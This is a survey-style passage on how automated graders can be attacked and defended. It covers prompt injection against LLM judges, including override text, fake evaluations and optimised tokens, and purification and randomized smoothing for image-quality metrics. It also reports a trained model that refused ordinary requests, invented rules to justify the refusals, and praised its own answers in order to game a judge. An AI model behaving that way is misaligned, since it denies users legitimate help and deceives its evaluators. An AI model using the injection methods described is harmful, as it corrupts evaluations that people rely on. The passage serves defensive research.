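Li and colleagues' framework, RobustJudge, covers eight tasks: translation, summarisation, three kinds of programming task, logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Logic has the fewest items, 56, and translation has the most, 600. Li and colleagues compared all fifteen attacks on translation, using four judges. The combined attack came first for every judge on every measure, with success rates of 94.55% in pointwise grading and 51.06% in pairwise grading. These figures come from the current version of the study. Surveys such as Al Masoud and colleagues' quote the first version, which reported a 100% success rate for the combined attack against three of the judges.

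Li and colleagues then compared tasks, averaging pairwise success over three attacks and four judges.

| Task | Pairwise attack success |
|---|---|
| Code summarisation | 74.0% |
| Text summarisation | 69.6% |
| Code generation | 61.7% |
| Code translation | 44.9% |
| Translation | 35.3% |
| Logic, mathematics and factual knowledge | 28.3% to 30.9% |

The study labels code summarisation and code generation inconsistently, so the figures for the two tasks may be swapped. Li and colleagues attribute the overall pattern to the judging criteria. They argue that a judge of summaries has to weigh fluency, relevance and completeness, which an attack can imitate, while a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. This is plausible, but there is no baseline without attacks to compare the rates against, so some of the difference may only reflect how hard it is to tell a good summary from a mediocre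 one.

The wording of the judge's prompt had an even larger effect. The next table shows the success of one attack, which imitates a completed evaluation, in pairwise comparisons of translations under four prompts. Three of the prompts are in common use, and Li and colleagues designed the fourth to resist attack.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.92% | 3.33% | 7.08% | 14.17% |
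| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.00% | 39.17% | 27.50% | 2.50% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.50% | 96.25% | 49.17% | 14.17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.67% | 0.00% | 73.33% | 1.67% |

When the attack supplied a false evaluation, switching from the short Vanilla prompt to the more detailed Arena-Hard prompt raised its success rate on Mistral-7B from 37.50% to 96.25%, but reduced it to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. When the attack supplied false reasoning instead, the same switch lowered its success rate on Mistral-7B from 40.83% to 1.67%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a prompt that protects one judge against one attack will protect another judge, or the same judge against a different attack.

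Li and colleagues designed the fourth prompt by replacing one component of Arena-Hard at a time and keeping changes that reduced attack success. They tested each change with one attack, one language pair and OpenChat-3.5 as the judge. With the resulting prompt, the judge writes its own translation before comparing the two answers. The prompt helped Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B considerably, even though neither was used to design it. Li and colleagues say that it consistently outperforms the existing prompts, but attacks on OpenChat-3.5 succeeded more often with the new prompt (6.11%, averaged over three attacks) than with Arena-Hard (2.08%).

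The prompt results also cast doubt on the 51.06% pairwise figure for the combined attack. On the same task, the attack's success rate, averaged over the four judges in the table, was about 20% with the Vanilla prompt, 25% with Arena-Hard and 27% with Google Vertex. Li and colleagues do not explain why the rate in the main comparison was about twice as high.

### Why fixed text can transfer better than optimised text

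Li and colleagues' most technically demanding attacks, which search for effective tokens, often on a stand-in model, were among the least successful. Their mean iSDR was negative on all four judges, meaning that, on average, scores changed less favourably than answer quality did. Attacks that used the judge's feedback to rewrite whole answers did better, but were still less successful than the combined attack in pairwise grading.

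The likely reason is that a token search fits its text to the weights of one model. The resulting text may strongly affect that model's output but be gibberish to any other. Another judge is then grading a poor answer with nonsense attached, which warrants a low score. Fixed injection text instead relies on behaviours that most chat models share, such as following instructions and recognising the format of a finished evaluation. Longer searches might also have done better.

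Attacks are much stronger when the attacker can optimise them against the real judge. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, tested this on two small three-billion-parameter judges. They added text to one of two answers and counted how often the verdict switched to that answer. Optimised text succeeded in 31.2% and 32.4% of cases, against about 5% for fixed persuasive phrases. Random text of the same length succeeded in only 1.2% and 1.5%, and successful attacks worked only about 3% of the time after their tokens were shuffled. The optimised text therefore worked mainly because of the order of its tokens, rather than its length or particular words.

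Text optimised against one model sometimes works on others. Al Masoud and colleagues report that text produced on Llama-3-8B by JudgeDeceiver, an attack by Shi and colleagues, succeeded 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4. JudgeDeceiver searches for text that reads fairly naturally and works in any position against a range of simulated competitors. These requirements probably rule out many solutions that would work only on the original model. Maloyan and colleagues report much lower success rates for the attack, 22.8% and 24.1%, but they describe it as a reusable template, so they may not have run the same procedure.

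Li and colleagues also tested PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service from Alibaba Cloud, by submitting one flawed answer to two versions of it. Five fixed injections and a standard search changed the scores only slightly, and a search tailored to the service produced no stable increase. Li and colleagues then added long stretches of irrelevant text to the optimised answer, and the scores varied widely with the length of the addition. On the standard version, the overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10. On the Plus version, it fell to about 1 at some lengths and was about 8 at the longest. An attacker who can resubmit could keep the best result, but one answer is too few to estimate how often this would work.

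### Why reasoning ability gave no consistent protection

In Li and colleagues' comparison of ten judges, stronger models were not reliably harder to attack. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.82% of the time but changed its scores little. Attacks on the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120B succeeded more often (92.10%) and changed its scores more (mean iSDR of 0.256). One attack, an instruction to ignore what came before, had a mean iSDR of 0.86 on this model, equivalent to 8.6 points out of ten. JudgeLM-13B, a much smaller model tuned for judging, had the lowest average attack success rate, but the rate ranged from 26.67% to 95.83% depending on the attack.

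All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are not estimates for judges released in 2026. Newer judges can still be sensitive to their prompts. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), replacing the base prompt with a long one lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3% and raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 94.8% to 98.0%. These accuracy figures cannot be converted into attack success rates.

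*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how reasoning can fail. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as a substitute for human judgement and trained smaller judges to reproduce the scores it gave to answers, on a scale from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained language models to score well with the small judges and had gpt-oss-120b evaluate the results.

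With the direct judges, most language models eventually received the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger judge only delayed the fall. With the reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b rose as well. But when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of the trained models, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. It refused ordinary requests, invented a rule to justify the refusal and added a favourable assessment of its own answer. The researchers rewrote the judge's prompt several times to counter this, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

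The trained model also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with those of another model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, above the 85.2% of Google's far larger Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, but a similar model trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 86.2% on them.

These learned attacks transferred from a small judge to much larger ones, unlike most of the token searches. This may be because Liu and colleagues trained the small judges on the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b as well as its scores. When they left the reasoning out, a judge with four billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as closely as before (85.10 against 85.94 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement), but the language models trained against it no longer scored well with gpt-oss-120b. The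 small judges trained on the reasoning had perhaps copied its flaws, which would let an attacker use them as substitutes for the larger model. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference, because the agreement figures were nearly equal.

More reasoning does not help a judge that starts from false information in the answer. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 tended to mistake requirements invented in the attacked answer for the user's own, and then marked down the competing answer for not meeting them. Reasoning may be more useful when the judge has evidence that the attacker cannot change. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this with records of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, which included the agents' actions, screenshots and stated reasoning. The researchers rewrote only the stated reasoning and measured how often nine judges passed a failed attempt.

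False claims of progress raised the rate at which GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V passed failed attempts by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident style, with no new claims, raised it by 5 to 10 points. The reasoning models o4-mini and GPT-5-mini were less affected, which the researchers attribute to closer use of the screenshots. One kind of rewriting still raised o4-mini's rate by 7.5 points, more than doubling it.

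## Cleaning images before they are graded

Pixel attacks combine thousands of tiny changes to an image, each chosen for its effect on one particular metric. In purification, the defender tries to disturb those changes by transforming the submitted image, then reports the metric's score for the cleaned version. The metric stays the same, so a defender can add purification to almost any metric without retraining it.

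Every real method leaves some score error and changes the picture somewhat. In Gushchin and colleagues' formula for the goal of purification, the weight λ sets how much change to the picture counts relative to score error. With a small λ, a badly blurred picture that gets the right score counts as a success. With a large λ, it can be better to leave a faint attack in place than to lose real detail removing it. Each method below applies a transformation that its designers expect to damage the attack more than the picture, rather than optimizing this formula directly.

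### What each transformation removes

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the finest patterns most heavily. An attack that changes each colour value by a step or two consists largely of fine patterns, so compression removes much of it, along with some real texture. Colour quantisation rounds the colours themselves, leaving fewer distinct ones.

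Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and a median filter replaces it with the neighbourhood's middle value. Both suppress changes that alternate from one pixel to the next, but they also suppress fine detail. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again has a similar effect.

Flipping an image moves the attacker's pattern of altered pixels without removing any of them. The attacker fitted the pattern to the metric's response at particular positions and in a particular orientation, so a mirrored pattern loses most of its effect. Rotation and cropping also move the pattern, and cropping discards part of the image. Adding random noise leaves the pattern in place and is meant to mask it.

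Learned restorers are designed to rebuild the picture. MPRNet is a three-stage network that removes blur, rain and noise. Real-ESRGAN normally enlarges low-resolution images and adds plausible detail, but a defender can run it without enlarging the image. Both are designed to produce a good-looking picture, whether or not it matches the original.

DISCO, which Ho and Vasconcelos published in 2022 to protect classifiers, learns from pairs of attacked and clean images. It predicts the clean colour of each pixel from the features of the area around it. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published the same year, uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the attacked image until the noise dominates the attack, then uses the model to remove both. The noise also hides fine detail, and what the model generates in its place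 may be wrong. The amount of noise is a compromise, because too little leaves the attack in place and too much changes the picture.

### Results with and without knowledge of the defence

Gushchin and colleagues tested 17 purification methods on 1,000 photographs from KonIQ-10k. They sorted the collection into ten clusters by amount of detail, colourfulness and human rating, then drew 100 photographs at random from each to get a varied sample. Their attacks on these photographs produced more than 215,000 images for the non-adaptive test. They tried five settings for methods with adjustable strength.

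The table gives the results from August 2024, averaged over attacks and metrics, with score error in per cent.

| Purification | Rank correlation, clean images | Score error, non-adaptive | Rank correlation, non-adaptive | Score error, adaptive | Rank correlation, adaptive | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 60.25 | 0.453 | – | – | 0 |
| Flip | 0.768 | 9.78 | 0.710 | 88.30 | 0.356 | 0.01 |
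| Sharpening | 0.741 | 55.59 | 0.416 | 110.31 | 0.267 | 1.61 |
| JPEG | 0.735 | 10.62 | 0.718 | – | – | 328 |
| Colour quantisation | 0.732 | 28.90 | 0.645 | – | – | 0.08 |
| Differentiable JPEG | 0.729 | 11.87 | 0.703 | 32.40 | 0.651 | 27.3 |
| Random noise | 0.707 | 16.84 | 0.693 | 55.65 | 0.567 | 31.8 |
| Crop | 0.706 | 15.99 | 0.575 | 22.23 | 0.441 | 0.33 |
| Real-ESRGAN | 0.703 | 29.32 | 0.576 | 37.15 | 0.552 | 5.58 |
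| FCN colour filter | 0.699 | 26.80 | 0.537 | 87.14 | 0.177 | 0.49 |
| DISCO | 0.688 | 8.59 | 0.677 | 55.27 | 0.505 | 72.1 |
| Resize | 0.688 | 14.09 | 0.598 | 81.06 | 0.241 | 0.38 |
| Rotate | 0.667 | 10.73 | 0.582 | 19.23 | 0.502 | 4.84 |
| MPRNet | 0.646 | 13.13 | 0.562 | 54.55 | 0.517 | 89.5 |
| Shrink and enlarge | 0.642 | 22.17 | 0.396 | 54.38 | 0.261 | 0.28 |
| Median blur | 0.637 | 16.93 | 0.424 | 59.49 | 0.416 | 0.25 |
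| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 18.28 | 0.347 | 49.17 | 0.278 | 1.54 |
| DiffPure | 0.566 | 17.47 | 0.549 | 27.56 | 0.466 | 2,627 |

If the attacker doesn't expect a defence, the methods that need the least compute work very well. DISCO has the lowest score error, but flipping comes close and takes only a hundredth of a millisecond, and JPEG compression gives the best ranking of attacked images. Flipping also doesn't make the scores of clean images less accurate. Quality metrics give a photograph and its mirror image almost the same score, probably because they are commonly trained on mirrored copies of their training images.

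An attacker who knows about the flip can cancel it. If *f* is the undefended metric, the defended metric scores an image *x* as *f*(flip(*x*)). The attacker finds a pattern that raises *f*'s score for the mirrored image, mirrors that pattern, and adds it to the original image. The defender's flip then turns the pattern back, so *f* receives it as the attacker designed it. This takes almost no extra computation and needs no larger change to the image.

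The adaptive score error for flipping is 88.30%, well above the 60.25% measured without any defence. The two should match, because a known flip gives no protection. The most likely reason for the gap is that the adaptive test used a different or stronger mix of attacks, for which the benchmark has no undefended result. That probably makes 88.30% a better baseline for the adaptive column than 60.25%. Random noise, with an adaptive error of 55.65%, would look almost useless against the 60.25% baseline. Against the 88.30% baseline, it removes over a third of the error, and differentiable JPEG removes nearly two thirds.

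Gushchin and colleagues attribute the better adaptive results to randomness. If the defender picks a random rotation angle or crop for each image, the attacker can't know where the pattern will end up. A pattern fitted to one angle is out of place at another, so the attacker needs one that works reasonably well at all of them, and such a pattern is usually weaker. Rotation and cropping do have the lowest adaptive score errors, at 19.23% and 22.23%.

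But randomness can't be the whole explanation. Gushchin and colleagues' list of methods that benefit from it includes differentiable JPEG and Real-ESRGAN, which normally give the same output every time. JPEG compression may resist attacks because the attacker can only use patterns coarse or strong enough to survive its rounding. Adding noise is purely random, yet it still has an error of 55.65%. Noise doesn't move the attack's pattern, and its effect on the metric mostly averages out over many pixels, so the attacker can work around it fairly easily.

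A standard way to attack random defences is to average the gradient over many random draws before each step. If the adaptive attacks in the benchmark used only one draw per step, the results for rotation, cropping and DiffPure are too favourable. The adaptive errors also vary widely, at 27.56% ± 15.41 points for DiffPure and 32.40% ± 19.40 points for differentiable JPEG, so their order could easily change with other metrics or attacks.

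No method leads on every measure. Rotation has the lowest score error under adaptive attacks, but differentiable JPEG preserves the ranking much better (0.651 against 0.502). Gushchin and colleagues conclude that no defence works in all scenarios.

### Running times

DiffPure takes 2.6 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor. Cleaning every frame of a ten-minute video at 25 frames per second would therefore take almost eleven hours. DISCO would take about 18 minutes, and flipping less than a second. DiffPure is practical for a defender who only has to check the winning entry in a contest, but it is too slow for an encoder that calls a metric thousands of times while compressing a film.

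Processing times depend heavily on the implementation. Ordinary JPEG compression took 328 milliseconds in the benchmark, twelve times as long as the differentiable version, although it is one of the least demanding operations in image processing. An earlier study, *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (Gushchin, Chistyakova and colleagues, 2024), reports about 16 images per second for JPEG and three for DiffPure, both several times faster than in the benchmark.

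### The damage to unattacked images

Blur, noise and compression are also faults that a quality metric is supposed to detect. Suppose a defender blurs two photographs, one sharp and one slightly out of focus. Both now look soft, and the difference that led people to prefer the sharp one is much smaller. The metric may still rank this pair correctly, but over many such pairs it will make more mistakes than it would without the blurring.

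On clean images, Gaussian blur lowers rank correlation from 0.748 to 0.569, and DiffPure lowers it to 0.566, the worst result of all 17 methods. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The resulting photograph is plausible but may have lost grain or texture that affected people's ratings of the original.

A defender who can't tell which images are attacked has to clean all of them, which also damages the unattacked ones. DiffPure lowers rank correlation by 0.182 on unattacked images and raises it by 0.096 on images with non-adaptive attacks. For JPEG compression, the loss is only 0.013 and the gain is 0.265. If most submissions are unattacked, DiffPure would make the overall ranking worse, while JPEG would do almost no harm.

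The choice of test images may partly explain why JPEG compression does little harm to clean images. The photographs in KonIQ-10k come from an online archive where most pictures are already JPEG-compressed, so another mild round changes little. Uncompressed images could be harmed more. The harm from every adjustable method also depends on its strength, and the benchmark reports the setting that ranked attacked images best. A lighter blur would harm clean images less but would presumably leave more of the attack in place.

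The earlier study shows how damage from cleaning can look like success. It applied 16 purification methods to ten attacks, mostly on a metric called Linearity, and measured the gap between the cleaned image's score and the original score as a percentage of the original. Gaussian blur shifted the scores of unattacked images by 24%, but after strong gradient attacks, the blurred images' scores were only 10% to 11% away from the originals. DiffPure shows the same pattern, with gaps of 15% on unattacked images and 7% to 8% after strong attacks.

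Cleaning probably appears to work better on attacked images than on clean ones because two errors cancel. The blur lowers the score by making the picture look worse, what remains of the attack raises it, and the score ends up near the original. Gushchin and colleagues also suspect that blur corrupts the image enough to push the score below its original value. The cancellation depends on the strength of the attack, so a defender can't rely on it. After the weakest attacks in the study, the blurred images' scores were 16% to 21% off.

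### Purification designed for quality metrics

Most of these methods come from research on classifiers. The earlier study proposed three for quality metrics, two of which try to repair the blur that DiffPure leaves. DiffPure+Unsharp sharpens the image after the diffusion model has cleaned it. DiffPure+Edge finds the edges in the picture and restores the pixels there from the attacked image.

Sharpening helped slightly. The average shift in score across clean and attacked images fell from 9.3% with plain DiffPure to 8.2%. The rank correlation between scores before and after rose from 0.746 to 0.750, a difference that could well be chance. This correlation compares the metric's scores with each other, not with human ratings, so it doesn't show whether the sharpened images get the scores they deserve. Sharpening also reduces blur that was in a photograph before the attack, and a metric could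 then miss that flaw.

On clean images, copying the edges back cut the shift in score from 15% to 7%, so the edges carry much of the information that DiffPure destroys. After strong gradient attacks, however, it raised the shift from 7–8% to 24–26%. Gushchin and colleagues suggest that Linearity relies heavily on edges. The shift may also have grown simply because the copied pixels contain the attack. At least one of the attacks deliberately concentrates its changes in textured areas, which the defender also wants to preserve.

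The third proposal, the FCN filter, is a small three-layer network that reverses one attack, AdvCF. AdvCF recolours the image instead of adding noise, so smoothing doesn't remove it. The researchers trained the filter on 160 recoloured images, with the originals as targets. After recolouring, it brought Linearity's scores to within 4% of their original values, the best result of any method, though plain rotation and flipping achieved about 5%. After strong gradient attacks, scores were still 55% to 59% off. In the later benchmark, the filter had the lowest rank correlation under adaptive attack, at 0.177. It can still be useful if the defender knows which attack to expect.

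*Adversarial Purification for No-Reference Image-Quality Metrics* (Gushchin, Antsiferova and Vatolin, 2025) also reports how the cleaned images looked to people. Each participant judged 25 pairs of images. The two images in a pair came from the same original and the same attack and differed only in the purification method. Because participants might click at random, the researchers included two pairs with an obvious answer and discarded everyone who got those wrong. They collected 72,425 responses from 2,897 people. They left out flipping, rotation and cropping because these change what the viewer sees in other ways.

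In the 2024 study, people preferred the images from Real-ESRGAN, MPRNet and the DiffPure variants, but Real-ESRGAN was also one of the worst at restoring Linearity's scores, with an average shift of 36%. Viewers chose the better-looking image over the one closer in quality to the original. That is the right choice for publishing photographs, but grading requires an image that keeps the original's faults, and a method that removes them would still do well in the preference test.

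### Work since 2024

Gushchin and colleagues report that the benchmark's 2025 conference version extends the tests to nine metrics and four image collections, including one of AI-generated pictures. It still tests 17 purification methods. The public leaderboard from MSU (2024), the Moscow university where the project is based, lists no update after its alpha release of 30 June 2024, and it ranks purification methods only by their non-adaptive results. A developer who picked a defence from such a ranking could easily choose flipping.

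Newer diffusion methods alter images less than DiffPure does. *MANI-Pure* (2025) adds different amounts of noise to an image's coarse and fine patterns instead of the same amount everywhere. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images for testing classifiers, its cleaned images had a structural similarity of 0.927 to the originals, compared with 0.834 for DiffPure. The attacked images had a similarity of about 0.82 before cleaning, so by this measure DiffPure brought them only slightly closer to the originals.

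*DBLP* (2025) reports a similar improvement over DiffPure, from 0.716 to 0.766, in a different test. Its model uses a map of the image's edges to help reconstruct the image. Removing the map reduced the defended classifier's accuracy only slightly but reduced image quality considerably. Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a purification method suits a quality metric. Both methods were designed to defend classifiers, and a closer match to the original image doesn't guarantee that a quality metric will return the original score.

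*BiRQA* (2026) tests purification on a quality metric. The metric picks which of two altered images is closer to the original. Accuracy is the share of its picks that match people's choices, so guessing would give about 0.5.

| Purification | Clean images | AutoAttack (white-box) | Square Attack (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.794 | 0.376 | 0.571 |
| Random flip | 0.751 | 0.422 | 0.606 |
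| Random rotation | 0.720 | 0.390 | 0.541 |
| DiffPure | 0.741 | 0.452 | 0.712 |

DiffPure helped most against both attacks, and it lowered accuracy on clean images less than rotation did. Rotation even lowered accuracy under Square Attack. Flipping did no harm in the 2024 benchmark, but here it lowered accuracy on clean images by four points, so it isn't harmless for every metric. Under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, the metric's choices matched people's less often than chance, whichever of these methods cleaned the images. An adversarially trained version of the same metric had an accuracy of 0.580 under AutoAttack and 0.782 on clean images.

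## Randomized smoothing and guaranteed score bounds

Tests of purification methods show only how well they resist the attacks tried. Flipping looked excellent until attackers took it into account, and a stronger attack may yet defeat the methods that survived. Randomized smoothing is what researchers call a certified defence, because it puts a mathematical limit on how far any sufficiently small change can move the grader's result. The limit holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it will draw. For image-quality metrics, the main drawback is that the limit covers only very small changes.

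### Grading noisy copies

The defender makes many copies of the submitted image, adds different Gaussian noise to each copy, grades them all and combines the results. The noise shifts every colour value by a random amount with standard deviation σ. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.12 means a typical shift of about 31 steps on the usual 0–255 scale, which looks like heavy grain. The defender can combine a classifier's results by majority vote, and numerical scores by mean or median.

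The noise masks attacks that are small compared with σ. Noisy copies of the attacked image are then statistically almost the same as noisy copies of the original, so the grader must give each answer at nearly the same rate for both. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the resulting guarantee depends only on how often the classifier gives each answer, so a defender can smooth any classifier without modifying it.

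With a majority vote, the guarantee takes the form of a certified radius. This is the largest change that provably cannot alter the winning class, measured by its Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. *Position* (2025) gives the usual formula, which builds on work by Cohen and colleagues from 2019:

*r* = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here *p*A is a cautious (low) estimate of the winning class's share of the votes, *p*B is a cautious (high) estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.12, shares of 80% and 20% give a radius of about 0.10, and shares of 95% and 5% give about 0.20. If the vote is too close to identify a winner, the method abstains.

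A quality metric has no classes to vote on, so Gushchin and colleagues divided each metric's range into ten equal segments and added two classes for scores below and above the range. Ten segments gave the best correlation with human ratings in their experiments. But the vote can't rank two images that fall in the same segment. The vote also works poorly for an image whose score lies on a boundary, because the noisy copies split almost evenly between two classes even if their scores differ by only a fraction of a point. Combining the scores directly avoids both problems.

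### Why the median gives tighter bounds than the mean

Suppose a metric runs from 0 to 100 and the noisy copies of an image average 50. All the copies might score close to 50, or half might score 0 and half 100. In the second case, a small change to the image could move many copies from one group to the other. A guarantee based only on the average and the range has to hold in that case too, so if the attack is half as large as σ, the new average is guaranteed only to lie between about 31 and 69.

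Most metrics give noisy copies of one image fairly similar scores, and a guarantee for the median can make use of that. Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic BIQA*, take the relevant theorem from work on object detection by Chiang and colleagues. Let *G*(*x*) be the median score of the noisy copies of image *x*. Then for every change *u* of Euclidean size up to ε,

*q*(Φ(−ε/σ)) ≤ *G*(*x* + *u*) ≤ *q*(Φ(ε/σ))

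where *q*(*p*) is the score that a share *p* of the noisy copies of *x* fall below. With ε at half of σ, Φ(−0.5) is 0.309 and Φ(0.5) is 0.691, so the bounds are the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy scores. If those percentiles are 49 and 51, no change of that size can push the median outside the interval from 49 to 51. The numbers 31 and 69 also appeared in the guarantee for the mean, since both calculations use Φ(±0.5), but there they were scores and here they are percentiles.

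To prove the upper bound, suppose an attack raises the median score to *y*. At least half of the noisy copies of the attacked image then score *y* or more. These copies follow the same normal distribution as the noisy copies of the original, shifted by at most half of σ. With a shift that small, any region containing at least half of the shifted distribution must contain at least 30.9% of the unshifted one. So at least 30.9% of the original's noisy copies score *y* or more, and *y* cannot exceed their 69th percentile. The lower bound follows in the same way.

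In practice, the defender must estimate the percentiles from a limited number of copies. With 2,000 copies, the 31st and 69th percentiles are roughly the 617th and 1,383rd scores in ascending order. To allow for sampling error, the defender uses scores somewhat further from the median, and the bounds then hold with a chosen level of confidence. The number of copies also limits the size of ε, because at least one score must lie above the upper percentile. Shumitskaya and colleagues calculate that 2,000 copies support an ε of at most about 3.3σ.

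The median is also less sensitive to outliers than the mean. If nine copies score 50 and a tenth scores 150, the mean is 60 but the median is still 50. This matters little for ordinary accuracy, so the median's main advantage is the guarantee. In *FS-IQA*, Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025) tested three no-reference metrics using the mean, the median and a mean that drops the extreme scores. All three methods had the same average rank correlation with human ratings, 0.66 at σ = 0.1 and 0.38 at σ = 0.25. They suggest that quality metrics rarely produce outliers because their training data already include noisy pictures.

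The theorem also applies when the defender has only the submitted image, as is the case in practice. If that image lies within ε of an unattacked original, the bounds computed from it must contain the original's smoothed score, because distance is symmetric. But the defender can't tell whether the attack stayed within ε, and the bounds apply to the smoothed score, which may be further from people's ratings than the ordinary score was.

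### The cost to accuracy and a trained denoiser

Smoothing makes the ranking of unattacked images less accurate, much as purification does, because the noise hides differences in quality. A defender can reduce the damage by running a denoiser on each noisy copy before grading it. The guarantee still holds, because the denoiser and the metric together are just another function that takes an image and returns a score.

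An ordinary denoiser tries to recover the original pixels. In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya and colleagues trained a small seven-layer network with two further aims. Its training loss has three parts:

- The pixel loss is the average squared difference between the denoised image and the original.
- The ranking loss penalises pairs of images that the metric, after denoising, puts in the opposite order from people.
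- The target loss is the squared difference between the metric's score for the denoised image and its score for the clean one.

The last two let the network leave uncorrected the errors that don't affect the metric and focus on those that do. The researchers also tried larger denoisers, including diffusion models, but these were 10 to 100 times slower and at most slightly better.

They tested the method, called DMS-IQA, on five no-reference metrics and three collections of photographs, with 2,000 noisy copies per image. They used σ = 0.12 for changes of up to 0.06, which makes the bounds the 31st and 69th percentiles, and σ = 0.18 for changes of up to 0.36, which makes them roughly the 2nd and 98th. The first table shows how much rank correlation with human ratings each version lost on unattacked images compared with the undefended metric.

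| Collection | Largest change covered | Median only | With ordinary denoiser | DMS-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KonIQ-10k | 0.06 | 0.254 | 0.102 | 0.061 |
| CLIVE | 0.06 | 0.291 | 0.051 | 0.022 |
| SPAQ | 0.06 | 0.128 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| KonIQ-10k | 0.36 | 0.384 | 0.143 | 0.085 |
| CLIVE | 0.36 | 0.434 | 0.064 | 0.037 |
| SPAQ | 0.36 | 0.254 | 0.036 | 0.023 |

The second table gives the distance between the upper and lower bounds, as a percentage of the undefended metric's range.

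| Collection | Largest change covered | Median only | With ordinary denoiser | DMS-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KonIQ-10k | 0.06 | 1.34 | 1.52 | 0.96 |
| CLIVE | 0.06 | 1.44 | 1.89 | 1.60 |
| SPAQ | 0.06 | 1.30 | 1.74 | 1.48 |
| KonIQ-10k | 0.36 | 5.29 | 6.84 | 4.29 |
| CLIVE | 0.36 | 5.55 | 8.30 | 7.06 |
| SPAQ | 0.36 | 4.85 | 7.61 | 6.28 |

Denoising makes by far the largest difference to accuracy. Without it, smoothing lowers rank correlation by 0.13 to 0.43, enough to make many metrics useless for ranking. The specially trained denoiser ranks images better than the ordinary one in every row, though the gain on SPAQ is tiny in the first setting. Shumitskaya and colleagues also claim that it does better on Pearson correlation, which measures how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line, but on SPAQ the ordinary denoiser lost less in both settings (0.008 against 0.024, and 0.024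 against 0.035).

Plain median smoothing has the narrowest bounds on CLIVE and SPAQ, but narrow bounds are easy to get with heavy noise, which makes pictures harder to tell apart and so bunches their scores together. A metric that gave every picture the same score would have bounds of zero width. The widths in the table are also percentages of the undefended metric's range, so if smoothing squeezes the scores into half of that range, a listed width of 5% is 10% of the smoothed metric's range.

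The denoiser works less well on unfamiliar images. On 500 pictures from KADID-10k, a collection of artificially damaged images, denoisers trained on a single collection lowered the rank correlation of the metric CLIP-IQA by 0.07 to 0.13. Training on all three collections reduced the drop to 0.04. Smoothing with the denoiser also makes grading about 300 times slower.

The smoothed metric did help in image denoising, where the optimisation was not intended as an attack. Shumitskaya and colleagues added noise to 100 photographs, then cleaned them by adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the score of a metric called DBCNN, with a light penalty on pixel error. The root-mean-square error was 0.173 with the undefended metric and 0.159 with the DMS-IQA version, which used only 100 copies per step. Plain median smoothing gave 0.176, so the smoothing noise alone brought no benefit. The experiment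 used one metric and one task, and no human raters judged the results.

### What the certified radius covers

The 2024 benchmark by Gushchin and colleagues includes six smoothing methods, four that use the majority vote over classes and two that use the median. The methods are so slow that the researchers tested them on only ten images per attack. The last column of the table shows how far the score can move when the image changes by up to a fixed distance, as a percentage of the metric's range.

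| Method | Combined by | Rank correlation, clean images | Certified radius | Abstentions | Guaranteed limit on score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | Vote | 0.63 | 0.19 | 5.3% | – |
| With denoiser | Vote | 0.78 | 0.20 | 6.4% | – |
| With one-step diffusion | Vote | 0.78 | 0.19 | 10.3% | – |
| DensePure (repeated diffusion) | Vote | 0.78 | 0.18 | 6.8% | – |
| Median smoothing | Median | 0.67 | – | – | 1.34% |
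| Median smoothing with denoiser | Median | 0.79 | – | – | 1.31% |

Four of the methods appear to rank clean images better than the undefended metrics, whose correlation of 0.748 was measured on 1,000 images. But the methods were tested on only ten images, and with so few, a measured correlation of 0.78 for one metric is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95. Averaging over seven metrics helps only a little if they all grade the same ten images. The benefit of denoising is more believable, because it raised the correlation of both the voting and the median methods by more than 0.1, and Shumitskaya and colleagues found the same benefit on much larger test sets.

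The certified radius is nearly the same for all four voting methods, at about 0.19. How large a change this covers depends on the scale of the colour values. Gushchin and colleagues define images on a scale from 0 to 255, but the radius makes much more sense on a scale from 0 to 1. On the larger scale, a radius of 0.19 would normally go with noise far fainter than one step in colour value, which could hardly have damaged the rankings as plain smoothing did. The noise levels in *Stochastic BIQA*, by an overlapping group of researchers, also fit the scale from 0 to 1.

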